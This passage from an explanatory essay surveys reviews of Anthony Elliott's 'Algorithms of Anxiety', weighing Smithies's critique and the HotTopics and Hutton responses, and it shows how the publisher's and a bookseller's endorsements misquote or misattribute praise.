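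Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is a separate question, and easier to investigate. Researchers could check whether newspapers and parliaments spend less time on jobs and surveillance when they spend more on extinction. The public, at least, seems able to worry about both. In a poll described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, job losses and the loss of human control over advanced AI were both among the most common fears.

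## How have reviewers judged the book?

There are two known scholarly reviews of *Algorithms of Anxiety*. Smithies, of the Australian National University, wrote a full review for *Thesis Eleven*, the social theory journal that had earlier published Brzeziński's joint review of two of Elliott's previous books. Alexandre Leskanich wrote the other for *The Political Quarterly*, and the publisher quotes one sentence of it. The remaining comments come mostly from a website for business executives, a newspaper column and the publisher's endorsements, so most of the serious criticism is Smithies's.

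### What Smithies admires

Smithies most admires Elliott's use of Freud. He names several writers who had already analysed how algorithms shape culture, but thinks Elliott adds a link to a much older argument, that modern society makes itself ill. Smithies takes the word "pathogenesis", a medical term for how a disease develops, from the historian Reinhart Koselleck, who applied it to the Enlightenment. On this view, algorithms, capitalism, fear and violence all belong to one condition, which Elliott psychoanalyses.

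The chapter on *Squid Game* especially impressed Smithies, who calls it "unremittingly powerful stuff". He says it connects algorithms to people's death drives in a way that Dostoevsky and Kafka would have understood. He praises the force of this interpretation but doesn't ask how anyone could tell whether it was correct.

He also agrees with Elliott that social theory needs updating to deal with algorithmic culture. He would have liked the book to discuss N. Katherine Hayles, who writes about "nonconscious cognition", the processing that brains and machines do without awareness. Her work could have helped Elliott, who needs to explain how software influences people without their noticing. She draws on cognitive science, where researchers can run experiments.

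### The algorithm and everything around it

Smithies suspects that critics of algorithms, not only Elliott, often make "a category error" by mistaking one component of digital technology for the whole. An algorithm needs chips, servers, stored data, networks and an interface, to which Smithies adds the marketing and the billionaires of Silicon Valley. He argues that together these form a digital modernity larger than Elliott's algorithmic one.

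Suppose a teenager watches short videos until two in the morning. Ranking software picks each video, but a designer chose to make the next one start automatically, and somebody else chose to make the phone buzz whenever a friend posted. The company earns more from advertising the longer he watches. A parent or regulator who blames only the algorithm may overlook autoplay, which is probably the easiest thing to change.

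Elliott does not appear to have published a reply, but he addressed some of the criticism in an interview with the Blog of the APA that appeared before the review. He describes society there as "a complex interplay of smart machines and clever people" and lists technologies including big data, blockchain and the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to the internet). He clearly knows that the digital world includes more than algorithms. He could also argue that algorithms deserve most of the attention because they do the choosing. For example, a server stores Maya's viewing history, but recommendation software uses that history to pick a Danish crime drama for her.

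This works well for Netflix but less well for Elliott's broader claims. In the interview he doesn't distinguish between "apps, algorithms and automation", and his examples of AI at work include airport doors that open automatically. A passport gate that compares faces does use machine learning, but an ordinary sliding door needs only a motion sensor, and people who walk through it aren't outsourcing a decision.

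Smithies identifies a real fault, but calling it a "category error" overstates it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's standard example of a category error is a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. Elliott's fault is simpler. He uses the name of one part loosely for many different things, so readers can't always tell which of them is supposed to cause the anxiety.

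### Does the book leave readers powerless?

According to Smithies, mistaking the part for the whole produces "a sense of powerlessness" about contemporary culture. He doesn't explain exactly how, but presumably people who think one hidden thing runs everything see no way to intervene, whereas they would see many ways to intervene in a system with many parts. He cites *Discriminating Data*, in which Wendy Chun argues that people are more likely to improve and regulate algorithms if they see them as designed by other people in particular historical circumstances.

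Smithies also says that this kind of analysis creates a "depressing sense of determinism". Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Elliott rather invites this criticism by calling his book an update of Ellul, who thought that technique drives its own advance.

Smithies also worries about the public mood. He quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor's warning in *The AI Mirror* that growing distrust of experts leads to "reactive fears and resentments of technology itself". He compares Elliott's approach to *Heart of Darkness* and *Apocalypse Now*, and asks whether scholars should make that journey or look for ways to steer technology somewhere better. He grants that both kinds of work are needed, and says Elliott's may even be braver because it risks strengthening the "dark enlightenment" it criticises, an anti-democratic current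 of thought with admirers in Silicon Valley. But he wonders whether the present moment is "too febrile" for such work.

Elliott does not sound like a determinist when he discusses what he wants to happen. He told the Blog of the APA that he hopes to help in "breaking the current cycle", and that his research has "directly influenced policy on AI". He has also worked with companies, mainly in Europe but increasingly in Japan. He would have little reason to do any of this if he thought technology could not be steered, and in his Paris project he says that delegation need not erode agency. Yet he is much more specific about the danger than about how to avoid it, so a reader could accept everything he says and still not know what to do.

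Smithies offers no evidence about how the book affects its readers, and even if it does depress them, Elliott could still be right. Smithies partly concedes this when he writes that a sense of powerlessness is "not entirely a bad thing", because people's experience of algorithms really is troubling. His argument that determinism is an error is stronger, because if Chun is right, determinists misdescribe how algorithms come about.

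### Farmers, protesters and journalists

Smithies then asks where the more hopeful stories are. He points to research on activists who used digital media to organise protests, rural Chinese communities that resisted mobile phones, and digital platforms that support sustainable journalism in Africa. He finds it "revealing" that critics in the global north (the world's richer countries) rarely consider such cases. He recommends the work of Payal Arora, whose books include *The Next Billion Users*. He accepts that digital colonialism is a major problem and that the companies that profit from surveillance will be hard to control.

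Elliott acknowledges in the interview that the digital revolution is unfolding "in complex and uneven ways across the globe". This is true, but it is an easy concession because he doesn't say what is different in Kenya or Brazil. He gave a better answer in 2019, when he wrote about the drones that carry blood to Rwandan clinics.

Some of Smithies's examples challenge Elliott's argument more than others. A protester who uses Twitter to gather a crowd still makes most of her own decisions, so the cycle of delegation and anxiety may not apply to her at all. Elliott could accept any number of such cases without changing his view of Netflix.

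The Chinese farmers are more awkward for Elliott's argument, though Smithies mentions them only in passing. Elliott starts by asking why people so often assume that they need new technology, and the farmers apparently didn't assume this. Comparing them with people who do would help show what produces the assumption. However, the study that Smithies cites dates from 2013, and living without a phone in rural China is probably much harder now.

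Smithies's point also affects how widely "algorithmic modernity" applies. If adults in most of the countries Gallup surveyed feel more positive than negative about AI, the dread Elliott describes may be more common in some societies than others. Someone who builds a theory mainly on American companies' products could easily mistake that dread for the general mood of the time.

### A version for executives

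An unnamed reviewer for HotTopics, writing for senior executives, says the book isn't "a rant against AI" and recommends it as a corrective to the usual business talk of scale, speed and productivity. The review mentions Elliott's discussion of the myth that algorithms are neutral, which uses the examples of biased hiring software, facial recognition failures and social media platforms that promote outrage because people click on it. The reviewer says executives should care about this because a single algorithmic mistake can destroy trust in a brand within days.

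The two reviewers disagree partly because they concentrate on different parts of the book. Smithies discusses *Squid Game* and the final catalogue of fears at length. HotTopics mentions neither and omits Freud, including the death drive, so its view of the book is naturally more cheerful.

HotTopics and Smithies also have different ideas of what makes a book gloomy. HotTopics looked for predictions of catastrophe and didn't find them, while Smithies objects to the bleak picture of how people already live. Both can be right, because a writer can be very pessimistic about everyday life without predicting catastrophe.

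Reviewers' judgments also depend on which readers they have in mind. An executive who learns that hiring software is biased can order a different product or tell the supplier to fix it. A job applicant rejected by the software may never learn that it was used. The same chapter could therefore strike the executive as a useful warning and the applicant as a description of her helplessness. HotTopics adopts the executive's point of view without comment, and draws the lesson that leaders should design systems "not just for performance, but for dignity".

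The reviewers nearly agree that the book needs more on what to do. HotTopics warns business readers who want "toolkits, case studies, or playbooks" to look elsewhere, and Smithies asks for analysis and "applied practice" that would help people change technology's direction. Their agreement is telling because a business website and a scholar have little reason to share a taste in books.

### Will Hutton's "epidemic"

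Hutton probably brought the book to its largest audience by interviewing Elliott on the We Society Podcast, in an episode released on 22 January 2025. He hosts the podcast for the Academy of Social Sciences, the British body he is president of. The episode's description includes the questions of whether warehouse workers are "on their way out" and how people should feel about power lying with Silicon Valley while governments and the public look on.

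Four days later, Hutton cited the book in his Guardian column, *AI is a force for good* (2025). He was mainly writing about Donald Trump, who had just scrapped Joe Biden's order requiring AI companies to share their safety tests with the government. Hutton wanted Britain to regulate AI properly and build its own, so that it would not have to depend on American companies.

Hutton's column gives Elliott's argument one sentence and mentions the podcast. Hutton writes that, as Elliott "comments" in his book, outsourcing decisions to machines is "provoking an epidemic of personal anxiety". Hutton doesn't put this phrase in quotation marks, so it looks like his own summary. He gives no figures for it, although just before this he cites Goldman Sachs's prediction that automation could eliminate 300 million jobs worldwide. The phrase suits Elliott's style, and he may have used it on the podcast,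 but it would still be a figure of speech. A measured finding would need to show that anxiety had risen, by how much and among whom, and that handing over decisions had caused the rise.

The column gives a small reason to doubt Smithies's worry about powerlessness. Hutton had absorbed Elliott's argument and responded by demanding regulation, a national industrial strategy and what he called "our own Boston Tea Party". But he is an influential journalist who already favoured active government, so a gloomy book may be less likely to discourage him than other readers.

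### Reviews and endorsements

The bookseller Booktopia lists nine favourable quotations under the heading "Industry Reviews", but only four are attributed to a journal or newspaper. The other five come from academics, including Helga Nowotny, who calls the book "a must read for all ready and willing to break the cycle". Nowotny is well placed to judge it, but she isn't a detached reader, because Elliott builds on her idea of the performativity of prediction. Endorsers, unlike reviewers, also have no obligation to mention a book's faults.

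Even the four published sources need to be read with care. The quotation from *Thesis Eleven* joins Smithies's "unremittingly powerful stuff" to a sentence from his last paragraph, which places the book in "the grand tradition of twentieth century cultural critique". The ellipsis between them omits all his main objections. A few sentences after the second extract, he warns against "making the same mistakes as the giants" of that tradition. He also uses "unremittingly" twice, the second time to complain about the "discourse of fear" that Elliott documents.

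The publisher's endorsement trims Hutton's sentence slightly and replaces an important word. Hutton wrote that Elliott "comments" that outsourcing provokes an epidemic of anxiety, and the endorsement changes this to "[shows]". The publisher may only have meant to tidy the grammar, but the change presents an opinion as a demonstrated fact.

Booktopia's page for *Algorithms of Anxiety* quotes Dalibor Stehno's review in the *Czech Sociological Review*, which is about another of Elliott's books, *Algorithmic Intimacy*. Stehno praises Elliott's treatment of "algorithmic technologies and intimacy" and his use of people's everyday experiences. The journal's record names *Algorithmic Intimacy* as the book under review and shows that Stehno submitted the piece in February 2024, months before *Algorithms of Anxiety* came out. Booktopia's page doesn't mention this, so a customer would reasonably assume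 that Stehno was praising the book on sale. His remark that the work is "empirically grounded" is the most misleading part, because many readers will doubt whether *Algorithms of Anxiety* is, and may take the remark as reassurance.

Leskanich's sentence, at least, is about the right book. He credits Elliott with "a perspicacious look" at today's "digital phantasmagoria of fear" and says that Elliott continues his critique of digital technology. Only the word "perspicacious" is a judgement, and the rest is description. A phantasmagoria was originally a magic-lantern show of ghosts, so the image could mean that Leskanich finds the fears partly illusory, or only that there are many of them. The extract doesn't show which. It contains no criticism, but that is weak evidence that Leskanich had none, given how the publisher cut Smithies's words.
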